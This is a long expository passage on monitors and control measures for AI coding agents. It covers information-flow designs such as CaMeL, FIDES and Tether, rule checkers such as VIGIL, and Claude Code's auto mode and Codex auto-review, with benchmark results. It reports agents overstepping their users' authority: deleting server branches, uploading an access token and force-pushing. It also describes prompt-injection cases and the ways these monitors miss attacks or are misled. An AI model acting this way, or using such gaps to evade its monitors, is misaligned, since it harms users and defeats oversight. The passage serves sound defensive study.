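A label records how sensitive data is, how trustworthy it is, or both. Suppose a company has four levels of sensitivity: Public, Internal, Sensitive and Secret. If a program combines files *a* and *b* into a new file *c*, the new file takes the higher of the two levels:

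*L*(*c*) = max(*L*(*a*), *L*(*b*)).

If a website may receive nothing above Internal, the monitor allows an upload of *c* only if *L*(*c*) is Internal or Public. The monitor tracks trust in a similar way. Anything a program computes from an untrusted web page is also untrusted, and the monitor can stop an agent from making a payment based on that result.

Labels can also name everyone who may read a document, as in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025). If Anna and Ben may read one document and Ben and Clara may read another, only Ben may read a summary of both.

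The monitor does not have to understand the data. If an agent reads a medical file and then writes a note that hints at who the patient is, the note carries the file's label even though it contains no name. A note about the weather written next would carry the same label, which is the kind of over-blocking Schneider described.

### CaMeL and FIDES

Two early designs applied this idea to language-model agents. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented CaMeL in 2025 as a defence against prompt injection. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains that CaMeL divides the work between two models. A planning model reads the user's request and writes a Python program that sets out the steps. A quarantined model reads e-mails, web pages and other untrusted text, but cannot change which steps the program takes.

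Suppose a user asks the agent to pay a builder's invoice. The program finds the invoice, has the quarantined model extract the account number, and makes the payment. An attacker who tampers with the invoice cannot add a step that forwards the user's mail, but can still substitute a different account number. CaMeL therefore tags every value with its sources and permitted readers, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes, and checks these tags before each tool call. A policy can then block payment to an account number that came from an outsider's e-mail.

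*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the prompt injection attacks in AgentDojo, the benchmark Ray used, and completed about as many tasks as before. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* extends the design to systems of several agents, and *CaMeLoT* adds temporal logic so that a program can check the plan before it runs. Because the plan is written in advance, the program can search it for a missing step, which is impossible for a gate with access only to past actions.

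FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, hides data from the planning model only when seeing it would restrict what the agent could do next. It stores the data in a variable, which the model can pass to a tool without seeing the contents. This is enough if a user wants a document sent to her manager. But if she asks the agent to do today's tasks from her to-do list, it has to find out what they are. FIDES can then have a quarantined model read the list and answer in a fixed format, which leaves an attacker much less room to insert instructions.

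With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every injection attack in AgentDojo. When the researchers switched the policy checks off, attacks succeeded against every design they tested, so the labels gave no protection without rules that used them. With the checks on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks with GPT-4o, and 16% more with OpenAI's o1, than a basic agent under the same kind of enforcement. With the checks off, FIDES's extra components reduced task completion by 6.3%. Costa and colleagues also point out that a model may misread what its user wants even when all the data is trustworthy, and labels do not reveal such mistakes.

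CaMeL and FIDES both work with tools whose effects the designer knows in advance. For example, a `send_email` function has a recipient and a body, and each can carry a label. By contrast, a terminal command may start a script that starts other programs, and the text of the command may not name the files those programs will open.

### How Tether checks a command

Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, deal with this by running the command first and deciding afterwards whether to keep its effects. The researchers are from Google DeepMind, Google and two American universities. For each command the agent proposes, their monitor goes through five steps:

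1. It runs the command in a disposable copy of the file system, so changes do not reach the real files.
2. It records the command's *system calls*, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, write to it or connect to a network.
3. It translates these records into a short list of abstract actions, such as "copy this file to that one" or "upload this file to that site".
4. It checks each abstract action against the policy and updates the labels.
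5. If the policy allows every action, it commits the changes to the real file system. Otherwise it discards them.

Tether cannot take back a request once it has left the computer, so a local proxy (a program between the command and the network) holds each outgoing request until the monitor has checked everything the command has done so far.

There are only 11 abstract actions. Six create, read, change, move, copy or join files, four send or receive data over the network, and one obtains administrator rights. Deleting a file counts as changing it. A command that makes thousands of system calls may reduce to a few of these actions.

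### The same upload, allowed and refused

Sistla and colleagues illustrate the method with a company's server inventory, `data/servers.csv`, which somebody has labelled Sensitive. The agent may read the inventory and may upload status reports to `api.github.com`, but must not upload the inventory. It proposes three commands:

| Step | What the agent proposes | Report's label beforehand | Tether's decision |
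|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Upload `scratch/report.txt` | Public | Allow |
| 2 | Copy `data/servers.csv` over `scratch/report.txt` | Public | Allow, and relabel the report Sensitive |
| 3 | Upload `scratch/report.txt` | Sensitive | Block |

The first and third commands are identical. A list of permitted files and sites would allow both because it doesn't track what happened between them. Tether allows the copy in step 2 because the data stays on the computer, and blocks the upload in step 3 because the report now has the inventory's label.

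The agent might first copy the inventory to a temporary file and then copy that file over the report. The label follows each copy, so the same rule still blocks the upload. The rule allows the agent to copy a public template to another file and upload that file, since no sensitive data has reached it.

A monitor that keeps only a log of past actions would find this harder. Sistla and colleagues compare Tether with Dogwood, an Amazon tool that checks each new action against such a log. A Dogwood rule has to describe every copy in the chain. If there are *m* kinds of action that can copy data, covering chains of up to *k* copies takes

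*m* + *m*² + … + *m*ᵏ

patterns. With three kinds of action and up to four copies, that is 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120, and a chain of five copies would match none of them. One broad rule could forbid uploading anything written after the agent touched the inventory, but it would also block the harmless template.

Tether keeps a label for the agent's working memory as well. When a command displays a file for the agent to read, the memory's label, *T*, rises to at least the file's level. Anything the agent then writes takes at least the level *T*. In the inventory example, the full rule for uploading a file *f* to an outside site is

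max(*T*, *L*(*f*)) ≤ Public.

Copying one file directly to another leaves *T* unchanged, because the agent has not seen the contents. The version in the experiments has no action that lowers *T*, so once the agent has read a Sensitive file, it can no longer upload even a public file to an outside site. The researchers say they could easily add a way to lower labels, but somebody would then have to decide when lowering one is safe.

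### What the proofs cover

The policy in the experiments has 24 rules. Seven control how data moves between files and into the agent's memory, six protect system files, ten control network traffic, and one restricts administrator rights. Tether blocks any action that a rule forbids, even if other rules permit it.

Twenty-four rules with long lists of exceptions are hard to check by reading, so Sistla and colleagues wrote them in Lean, a programming language that is also a theorem prover. They proved seven properties that hold for any starting labels and any sequence of allowed actions. For example, Secret data never leaves the local network, and the agent cannot obtain administrator rights after it has seen untrusted or Sensitive data. They used a language model to write the proofs, but Lean checks every step, so trusting the proofs doesn't require trusting the model.

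These guarantees are like those from the aircraft proofs, and they also depend on assumptions. Tether's proofs assume that the list of abstract actions includes everything the command did, just as the proof about the car assumed a limit on acceleration.

### Tether compared with auto mode

The researchers tested Tether on recorded runs from two benchmarks. MonitoringBenchHonest contains system-administration tasks, and LinuxArena contains tasks on larger software systems with several services. In some runs the agent does only its main task, while in others it also carries out a harmful side task, such as sending out a secret file.

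They replayed the same runs through an open-source implementation of Claude Code's auto mode, in which a language model (here Claude Sonnet 5) decides whether to allow each action. They tested it with its default rules and again with Tether's policy and labels added to its instructions.

| Benchmark | Monitor | Harmful runs caught | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MonitoringBenchHonest | Tether | 199 of 199 | 5 of 218 (2.3%) |
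| | Auto mode, default | 173 of 199 | 77 of 218 (35.3%) |
| | Auto mode with the policy | 164 of 199 | 32 of 218 (14.7%) |
| LinuxArena | Tether | 145 of 145 | 69 of 1,372 (5.0%) |
| | Auto mode, default | 142 of 145 | 78 of 1,372 (5.7%) |
| | Auto mode with the policy | 143 of 145 | 23 of 1,372 (1.7%) |

Across both benchmarks, Tether caught all 344 harmful runs, while auto mode caught 91.6% by default and 89.2% with the policy. With the policy, the model was less likely to block harmless work, but it applied the list of permitted sites inconsistently. With or without the policy, the model also missed attacks inside scripts, because the command that started a script did not show what the script would do. Its verdict on the same run could change from one attempt to the next.

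Most of Tether's advantage comes from MonitoringBenchHonest. On LinuxArena, auto mode with the policy missed two attacks that Tether caught, but it blocked 46 fewer harmless runs. A company that lost hours of work to every false block might reasonably prefer auto mode with the policy in that setting.

If the runs were independent, zero misses in 344 would still be consistent with a miss rate of up to about 0.9% at the 95% confidence level. They are not fully independent, because all 199 attacks in MonitoringBenchHonest come from only four kinds of side task. The agents in the recordings also could not react to being blocked, and Ray's experiments suggest a live agent might try something else.

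### Which runs were in scope

Sistla and colleagues claim a perfect result only for runs that were "in scope". They first excluded runs that needed outside services they could not imitate and runs they could not replay to the end. They then kept only runs in which every action ran in the foreground, could be recorded by Tether, and could be represented by one of the 11 abstract actions. This ruled out runs with background processes or database queries.

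They also excluded "purely semantic" attacks, which break no rule about where data flows. Suppose a user asks an agent to repair a login page and the agent adds a backdoor. The agent has changed a file it was supposed to change and sent no data anywhere forbidden. With such attacks excluded, a monitor that enforces flow rules should catch nearly everything that remains, so the 100% is mainly evidence that Tether recorded and translated the commands correctly. The comparison also doesn't measure how auto mode would do on the excluded attacks, where a model that reads code might have the advantage.

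Sistla and colleagues report that no formal monitor could handle some runs, because a language model is needed to inspect their content. They put the share of such runs at 28.2% for MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1% for LinuxArena, but they give no counts and don't clearly state what the percentages are of. The passage discusses "the remaining trajectories" that the researchers could replay, which suggests that these are percentages of the out-of-scope runs, not of the whole benchmark.

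The other figures in the passage help narrow down which runs the percentages are based on, but they don't settle it. A stricter policy that blocks all background processes and database use would intercept another 36.3% of MonitoringBenchHonest runs and 71.5% of LinuxArena runs. For LinuxArena, this and the earlier share add up to 93.6%. If the total included the 1,517 in-scope runs, they could make up at most the other 6.4%, so there would have to be more than 23,000 replayable runs. That seems unlikely for a benchmark with about 340 main tasks. If the total is only the out-of-scope runs, about 35% of those in MonitoringBenchHonest fall into neither group, and the paper does not explain what they are. The percentages might also cover only attacks, in which case LinuxArena would have to include about 2,300 replayable attacks.

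On any of these interpretations, a person or a model would have to read a substantial minority of the runs concerned. But calculating Tether's miss rate from these shares would require the missing counts. The stricter policy does not fully solve the problem for the remaining runs either, because it would stop an agent from using a database for legitimate work. The paper reports no false-block rate for this policy.

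### Where the complexity went

Tether's rules are simple enough for Lean to check, and its monitor has to handle only 11 actions. Most of the complexity is in the layer that turns system calls into those actions. This layer has to track which program started which, which files each one has read, and how data passes between them. It also has to recognize every way the operating system can move data from one file to another. If it misses one, the label does not follow the data, and the proved rules give the wrong answer.

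The trusted base is therefore much larger than the policy: it also includes the operating system kernel, the system-call recorder, the disposable file system, the network proxy, the translation into abstract actions, and Lean itself. Sistla and colleagues call the tracing layer a "best-effort prototype" and had to test it because they could not prove it correct.

They generated sequences of file operations with known correct labels, carried them out in various ways, and compared Tether's decisions with the correct ones. They also instructed a language model to get data past the monitor or alter protected files. These tests revealed faults in the tracing layer. The model's attacks succeeded 40% of the time against the first version and never against the third.

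Anderson's warning about failed break-ins applies here too, especially since the attacks covered only ten tasks in a small artificial environment and only actions within Tether's scope. Still, the researchers could trace each successful attack to a particular fault and correct it. Rewording a judge's instructions after a miss gives much less assurance that the judge will catch a similar case.

### False blocks from cautious tracking

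System calls show that a program read one file and wrote another, but not whether anything from the first ended up in the second. Tether labels the second file as if something did. If a script reads a secret key to log in to a server and then writes the date to a log file, Tether labels the log file Secret, like the key.

Tether blocked 74 of the 1,590 harmless runs, for three reasons:

| Reason | Runs |
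|---|---|
| The agent edited a protected file without the task asking for it | 50 |
| A command opened a Secret or Sensitive file | 17 |
| The agent contacted a site that the task had not mentioned | 7 |

A typical case in the second row is a search of the whole disk for a word. The search program opens every file, including the secret ones, so Tether assumes the agent has read them all. Sistla and colleagues regard this as a basic limitation of monitoring system calls.

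They argue that Tether was right to flag the other 57 runs, and suggest that it could ask the user instead of blocking. If they are right, cautious tracking caused false blocks in only about 1% of the harmless runs. But some of the 50 edits happened while the agent was installing software, and a user who wanted the software would probably have considered the block a mistake.

If one run in 1,000 were harmful, Tether would stop that run and about 47 harmless ones.

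### Who writes the labels

Tether can follow a label through any number of copies, but someone has to assign the label first. In the experiments, the labels come from patterns in file names. Files that hold cloud passwords are Secret, a record of past commands is Sensitive, and a file that matches no pattern is Public and Trusted. If an employee saves a list of patients as `notes.txt`, the agent may upload it without breaking any rule. Labelling every unmatched file Secret would prevent this, but the agent could then do hardly any work.

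For each task, the researchers adjusted the labels and the lists of permitted files and sites, using the description of the main task but no information about the attack. A company would have to do this whenever it gave the agent a new kind of job. The 24 rules were also revised repeatedly. A language model proposed a policy and the researchers tried it on benchmark runs, repeating this until the policy satisfied the seven properties without blocking too much harmless work. The false-block rates may therefore be higher on tasks not used in the revisions. Sistla and colleagues mention that practical policies for SELinux, an access-control system for Linux, took the security community about five years to develop.

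A label also gives only a file's general sensitivity. It can mark a biopsy result as Sensitive and permit uploads to the hospital, but it doesn't record that the patient asked for one particular doctor not to see the result. A language model could read the files and assign finer labels. Sistla and colleagues similarly suggest handling semantic attacks by having a trusted model translate what it reads into abstract actions. The guarantees would then hold only if the model was right, as with the privacy norms for e-mail.

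### Missing evidence in recorded runs

Some rules for coding agents concern the order of steps more than the movement of data. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) enforces rules from the documentation of "skills", packages of instructions and scripts that companies publish for agents. In one example, involving software for a self-driving car, an agent estimates how the camera moved and must validate that estimate before using it to pick out moving objects. In the recorded run, every call looked normal, but the agent broke the rule by skipping that check and validating only the final result.

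VIGIL uses a language model to translate the documentation into temporal rules. It then compares the run with those rules using a solver, a program that tests whether a set of logical statements can all be true. VIGIL caught 69 of 72 violations and raised false alarms on 8 of 80 harmless runs. Claude Opus 4.6, judging the same runs, caught 48 violations and raised 5 false alarms.

VIGIL treats anything missing from the record as not having happened. In one violation it missed, a script created an archive and then deleted the original file without the integrity check that the rules required in between. The archiving and the deletion both happened inside the script, so neither appeared in the record. The researchers attribute the false alarms to how the rules were translated. In one case, the documentation restricted bulk changes to a calendar, but the model left out the word "bulk", so VIGIL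 flagged the agent for moving a single appointment.

The count of three misses may be an undercount because Li and colleagues kept a violation in the test only if they could identify the broken rule and the steps that broke it from the recorded run. They excluded the other cases, which a monitor working from the same record would be most likely to miss.

Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, measured how much evidence the common benchmarks contain. They wrote five general rules in temporal logic and applied them to existing recordings. Each rule requires approval before a risky kind of action, such as deleting something, paying somebody or sending data out. The rules flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks on GPT-4o in AgentDojo and 71.8% of the attacks in STAC, where each call looks harmless until the last one. They also flagged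 29.3% of AgentDojo's harmless runs.

The logic could express "no payment without approval", but the recordings contained almost no approvals, with none in 6,899 AgentDojo runs and explicit ones in only 6 of 483 STAC attacks. The rule therefore amounted to "no payment", and a list of forbidden words would have worked equally well. None of the three attack benchmarks examined recorded the time of each action, so they couldn't be used to test a rule that approvals expire after a day.

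AgentDojo could not have recorded approvals, because each run contains only one user message, so the user cannot answer a proposal. τ-bench, an earlier version of the customer-service benchmark that Reddy and colleagues used, has about seven user messages per run. In 52.5% of its 1,980 runs, the user gave permission before the agent changed anything, compared with 0.6% in STAC.

Better evidence made the rules more precise. AgentDojo's banking runs show whom the user has paid before, so Kekatos and colleagues changed the payment rule to flag only transfers to unknown payees. The share of harmless runs it flagged fell from 44% to 24%, and the share of attacks it caught fell from 79% to 70%. That comparison included only 25 harmless runs, but the number of false alarms also fell in a pool of 700 from many models.

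An attacker can also tamper with this history. Adding one line that made the attacker's account look like a past payee cleared 94% of the transfers the rule had flagged. The researchers then changed the rule to accept a payee only if the name came from a lookup the agent had made, and the attack stopped working. Both versions had scored the same on the original recordings, so a test without an attacker would not have shown which one was safe.

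Kekatos and colleagues propose that benchmarks record twelve facts about every action, including its time, recipient, data source, any approval, and the state of the system before and after. This would make many more rules testable, but not all. They estimate that in about 29% of the STAC cases, the harm is in the content, such as harmful text, and can't be detected from the structure of the run. On R-Judge, a benchmark where most unsafe runs involve this kind of harm, their five rules flagged 23.6% of unsafe runs and 16.3% of safe ones.

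In one R-Judge case, an agent gives a dog-walker permanent access to a smart lock without the owner's consent. If the record had an approval field, a rule that requires earlier consent for permanent access would catch this, and would allow the same action when the owner's consent was recorded. If the owner had written "let her in whenever she needs to", someone would first have to decide whether to record that as consent to permanent access.

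## Claude Code's auto mode: a language model that approves each action

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. By default, it used to ask the developer to approve each step. In March 2026 Anthropic introduced *auto mode*, in which a language model gives or refuses most of these approvals. The model has to decide whether the user's words amount to consent to a particular action, the same question raised by the dog-walker's access to the smart lock.

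Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives two reasons for the change. Users were accepting 93% of the requests, and many had stopped reading them closely. The company also kept a log of incidents in which agents deleted branches from a server, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to alter a live database. No attacker was involved. The agent was trying to help but went further than its user intended, which Anthropic calls "overeager" behaviour.

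### Which actions the model checks

Auto mode sorts the agent's actions into three tiers:

1. Actions on a fixed allowlist go ahead. They use tools that cannot change anything, such as reading a file or searching text, and users can add their own entries.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also go ahead unchecked, because developers can review them later through version control, which keeps earlier versions of the files.
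3. Everything else goes to a *classifier*, a language model acting as a judge. This tier includes shell commands, web requests, outside services and changes to files elsewhere on the computer.

Some fixed rules take priority over the classifier. A user's rule forbidding an action applies first, according to Anthropic's configuration guide, and the program enforces it whatever the model's instructions are, according to the company's guide to permissions. Auto mode also sets aside any user rule broad enough to permit arbitrary code, such as one that allows every Python command, because the classifier would otherwise never receive the most dangerous commands. Anthropic admits that its list of such rules is incomplete. The exemption for edits doesn't cover certain protected paths, including the folder where version control keeps its records, according to Anthropic's guide to permission modes.

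The classifier works in two stages. The first outputs yes or no as a single token (a word or part of one), with instructions to err on the side of blocking. The second stage runs only if the first flags the action. It processes the same input again and writes out its reasoning before deciding. It can therefore reverse a mistaken block but can't catch an action that the first stage wrongly allowed.

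When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach rather than try to get around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, auto mode stops the agent and asks the user to step in. If the agent is running unattended, the program ends.

### What the classifier receives

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes everything else the agent wrote, so the agent cannot argue for an action by claiming, for example, that the user approved it earlier. Anthropic also removes the results of tool calls, because an attacker could hide instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. If the agent follows a hidden instruction to send the project's passwords to a website, the classifier receives the command that sends them but not the file containing the instruction, and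 the user's messages contain no such request.

Anthropic also tried giving the classifier other combinations of inputs. Adding the agent's prose and the tool results made it worse at catching overeager actions. When it saw only the tool calls, it missed the fewest but blocked things the user had plainly requested. This fits Ray's finding that a judge can recognize a lack of consent only if it knows where an instruction came from.

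Auto mode gives great weight to the user's messages. *Ajar* (2026), a comparison of defences for agents, recorded auto mode's verdicts when instructions for particular calls were in the system prompt. The system prompt contains the standing instructions an agent receives before the conversation starts. When the researchers moved the same instructions to the user's message, auto mode allowed every call they presented.

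That creates a problem when one agent delegates work to another. The second agent receives its task where a user's message would be, so everything it does would look authorized. Anthropic therefore runs the classifier when the first agent delegates the task, while the task is still recognizable as that agent's own, and again when the results come back.

Withholding tool results also leaves the classifier with less context. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier cannot check whether the agent found it in a list or made it up. Anthropic accepts this limitation because it protects the classifier from instructions hidden in tool results. A separate program scans the results that the agent reads and attaches a warning to anything suspicious.

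### "Clean up old branches"

A branch is a separate line of work on a program's code. It can exist on a developer's computer, a shared server, or both. In one case from Anthropic's log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the server, selected those whose names matched a pattern, and issued a command to delete them.

The classifier first compares such a command with more than twenty block rules, which fall into four groups: destroying data or sending it out, weakening security, relying on code or services the agent has no reason to trust, and bypassing review or interfering with other people's work. Deleting branches from the server falls under the first group. The classifier then checks the exceptions, such as the one for installing software that the project already lists, and finds that none applies.

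Finally, the classifier checks what the user authorized. Anthropic instructs it to treat everything the agent chose for itself as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. Here the agent chose the server and the pattern, and the user may have meant only the copies on her own computer, so it should block the command.

Suppose the command deletes two branches called `old-login` and `old-search` from the server. Anthropic's instructions point to different verdicts depending on what the user wrote:

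| The user's message | Is the deletion destructive? | Did the user authorize it? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Clean up old branches" | Yes | No, she named neither the server nor the branches | Block |
| "Can we get rid of the old branches?" | Yes | No, this is a question | Block |
| "Delete old-login and old-search from the server" | Yes | Yes | Allow |

The command is equally dangerous in every row. A monitor that recognized only danger would have to block all three or allow all three.

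Since August 2026, auto mode has had one category of actions that the classifier should never approve, even if the user asks for them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) calls these "hard denies" and describes them as actions such as sending code or secrets to an outside party. A user who wants such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command herself. The classifier therefore doesn't have to judge whether the user consented, but it still has to recognize that a particular upload is a leak, so a hard deny can fail through misclassification, while a user's own fixed rule cannot.

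### Misses in which the classifier saw the danger

Anthropic's March post reported results on three sets of actions.

| Test set | Number of actions | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tool calls by Anthropic employees | 10,000 | 8.5% blocked | 0.4% blocked |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | 6.6% missed | 17% missed |
| Synthetic attempts to send data out | 1,000 | 1.8% missed | 5.7% missed |

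The second stage reduced false blocks from about 850 to about 40 in 10,000 calls, but it also raised the share of real overeager actions that got through to 17%, or about nine of the 52. The sample is too small to estimate that rate precisely. It also includes only actions that an employee refused or that somebody flagged afterwards, so it omits dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to the action. For example, one user had said "Clean up the PR", meaning a pull request (a set of changes waiting for review). The classifier treated this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the code's shared history. In other cases, it treated the user's approval of a similar earlier action as approval of the new one. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording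 the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

### An independent test with ambiguous requests

When auto mode came out, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warned that the classifier might allow risky actions if the user's intent was ambiguous. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They wrote 128 requests to delete branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or remove stored files. The requests varied in how specific they were, how many things they might affect, and how much was at stake. For each request, they used the ticket number, owner and environment to decide in advance which targets the user had authorized.

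The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that would have changed something. Another Claude model labeled each action by comparing it with the list of authorized targets. A person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 44.

| Actions | Unsafe actions missed | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| The 160 that reached the classifier | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
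| The 93 edits inside the project folder | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 |

The edits got through because auto mode never checks them. When the agent could not find the usual command for deleting a stored file, it opened the list of stored files in the project folder and removed the file's entry. In this test, removing the entry counted as deleting the file. Most real cloud storage does not work that way, so the result applies mainly to projects in which a file in the folder controls a live system.

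The unchecked edits account for about 11 of the 64 percentage points between Anthropic's 17% and the 81%. The rest comes from differences between the two studies' cases. Ji and colleagues deliberately placed authorized and unauthorized targets side by side and counted any action outside the authorized set as unsafe. Anthropic's 52 actions came from ordinary work, and a person had objected to each one. Ji and colleagues say that the two rates are not comparable. We therefore can't use the 81% to predict how often auto mode fails in normal use, or the 17% to judge how well it handles vague requests.

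The branch clean-ups are the most informative part because all the commands the agent used reached the classifier, and because Anthropic had given this task as an example of what auto mode would block. The classifier missed 17 of 22 unsafe actions. It tended to block commands that deleted many branches at once and allow a command that deleted one branch belonging to somebody else. Ji and colleagues suggest that it was judging the size of the action instead of checking who owned the branch. The classifier would need the list of branches and owners to check ownership, but that list is a tool result, so it is withheld from the classifier.

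Auto mode brought little overall benefit on these 128 tasks. The agent completed 42 safely with auto mode and 38 with all permission checks off. Ji and colleagues ran each task once, so a difference of four could easily be due to chance.

### When the command does not show the harm

As with `python build.py`, the text of a command may not show the danger. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, which normally deletes the temporary files from an earlier build and builds the program again. A file called the Makefile determines what gets deleted. In one of the paper's two example projects, the command deletes only build files, and in the other it also deletes the source code and its history.

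The researchers built 102 tasks in which the user asks the agent to use a tool that, unknown to the user, deletes or overwrites a file. Each task has a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool. They ran the tasks through the official Claude Code program, using other companies' models as the agent and the classifier, so the results are more about auto mode's design than about Anthropic's own classifier.

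| Approval method | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None (outside Claude Code) | 71.6% | – |
| Auto mode | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper, in place of auto mode's classifier | 6.9% | 2.0% |

Caper, the researchers' own system, runs a command before deciding whether to keep its effects, as Tether does. Instead of applying fixed rules, it has a language model decide from a short report of what the command changed, read or tried to send. This was the same model auto mode had used as its classifier, so the improvement came from giving it better information.

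These tasks suit Caper because every harm is hidden in a tool and appears in the files as soon as the tool runs. On SABER, a broader set of 682 tasks, using Caper inside Claude Code reduced harmful outcomes from 14.8% to 10.0%. Neither set includes an attacker who knows about Caper and writes a tool that does no harm on its first run.

Anthropic's instructions tell the classifier to examine a script that the agent has written and is about to run, because the script's text appears in an earlier tool call. If the script was already in the project, its text would appear only in a tool result, which helps explain auto mode's misses in the comparison with Tether.

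In August, Anthropic began giving the classifier selected facts about its environment. It now receives a summary of which files have changed before it checks a command that could discard unsaved work, and information on whether the destination is public or private before it checks a code upload.

### The evidence for making auto mode the default

Anthropic made auto mode the default for Claude Code's individual and team plans on 14 August 2026. It published several studies in support of the decision, all of which it had conducted or commissioned itself.

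In the largest, a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for what they knew to be a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%). Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two caught the command, which is enough to fill in the remaining cells:

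| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| **Auto mode blocked** | 137 | 800 |
| **Auto mode allowed** | 6 | 110 |

Requiring both approvals would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode stopped alone. The testers also became less careful, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate stayed the same.

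However, the testers were working in a test environment and had no files of their own to lose. The commands were also clearly dangerous, so the study mainly measured whether people noticed danger. Most of the misses Anthropic examined in March were about consent, and a hired tester following someone else's instructions is a poor substitute for a user who knows what she meant. The published comparison doesn't include a false-block rate for either side.

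Apollo Research, a British AI safety organization, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve the classifier, and Apollo then tested it again on attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. The classifier caught about half of the unseen attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. This is good evidence that the changes did more than fit the classifier to examples Anthropic had studied. When the attacks Anthropic had been able to study are also counted, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

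Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June. It found a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. A language model scored harm on a ten-point scale. "Seriously harmful" means a score of at least 7, which is the score for deleting rows from a production database.

The comparison included only sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. This could distort the result. Suppose 1,000 manual sessions and 1,000 auto-mode sessions each contain six serious harms, all in flagged sessions. If the system flags 100 of the manual sessions and 250 of the auto-mode sessions, the rates of harm per flagged session are 6% and 2.4%, even though auto mode prevented no harm. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions were flagged in each mode.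 People who choose auto mode may also be doing different work.

Another commissioned study, by Trajectory Labs, tested 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But with permission checks off, the success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09% on average, so there were almost no successful attacks for the classifier to prevent.

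By 12 November 2026, interactive sessions started in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Unattended runs and the configuration for American health data still start with manual approval.

### OpenAI's auto-review

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar feature. In its usual mode, Codex works inside a *sandbox*, a set of limits enforced on the computer. It can read files, edit those in a chosen folder and run local commands, but it cannot use the network. It has to ask before doing anything outside these limits. With auto-review, a second model answers instead of the user, and OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that the limits stay the same.

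*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates OpenAI's internal use with 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. After four of the refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue. After the other three, it stopped and asked the user.

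OpenAI's reviewer missed 9.7% of synthetic overeager actions. Anthropic's missed 17%, but its cases came from real work, so the figures do not show which reviewer is better. Trajectory Labs tested both products on the same attacks and found that 5.83% succeeded against Codex with auto-review and 19.03% against Codex with full access. Anthropic commissioned that test and notes that OpenAI has since released a new version of auto-review.

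The two designs leave different actions unchecked. Auto mode sends a local shell command to its classifier even if the command affects only the project folder. Auto-review skips such commands, so Codex could delete the user's own work inside the sandbox without review. Wu and colleagues left Codex out of their comparison because most of the harmful actions in their tests would not have reached its reviewer.

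OpenAI's reviewer also has to judge consent, because OpenAI says it approves low-risk actions and those high-risk ones that the user has sufficiently authorized. Trębacz and colleagues caution that auto-review does not guarantee security. Their testers misled it into approving commands, and a model that was hiding its intentions could write a harmless-looking request or stay inside the sandbox. In May 2026, OpenAI's documentation still listed the user as the default reviewer and auto-review as an option.

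### Which parts are simple

Several parts of auto mode are simple enough to verify. A program can look up a tool in the allowlist, check a command against a user's rule, remove tool results from the classifier's input and check whether a count has reached three or 20. Codex's sandbox is larger, but it also enforces a limit without interpreting language.

A simple part can still rest on a false assumption. The exemption for edits inside the project folder worked as Anthropic designed it when it let through all 51 unsafe edits in Ji and colleagues' test. Anthropic had assumed that a later review could undo any damage, which is false when a file controls a running service. ONR raised the same kind of objection to using pump speed as a sign of flow.

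The classifier is not simple in any of the three senses. Its rules take pages of ordinary language, its mechanism is a large language model, and it may encounter any command a developer might run. In March it ran on Sonnet 4.6, which could also be the model running the agent, so its independence was doubtful. Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better at recognizing both risk and the user's intentions. A designer who wants fewer misses therefore has a reason to make the monitor more complex, contrary to the simplicity premise.

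Anthropic reports miss rates of about 6% to 17% for the full classifier. These rates are lower than ONR's default of 30% for complex technology, but far above one failure in 1,000 demands, where ONR's best class begins.

### Whether a tired human is the right comparison

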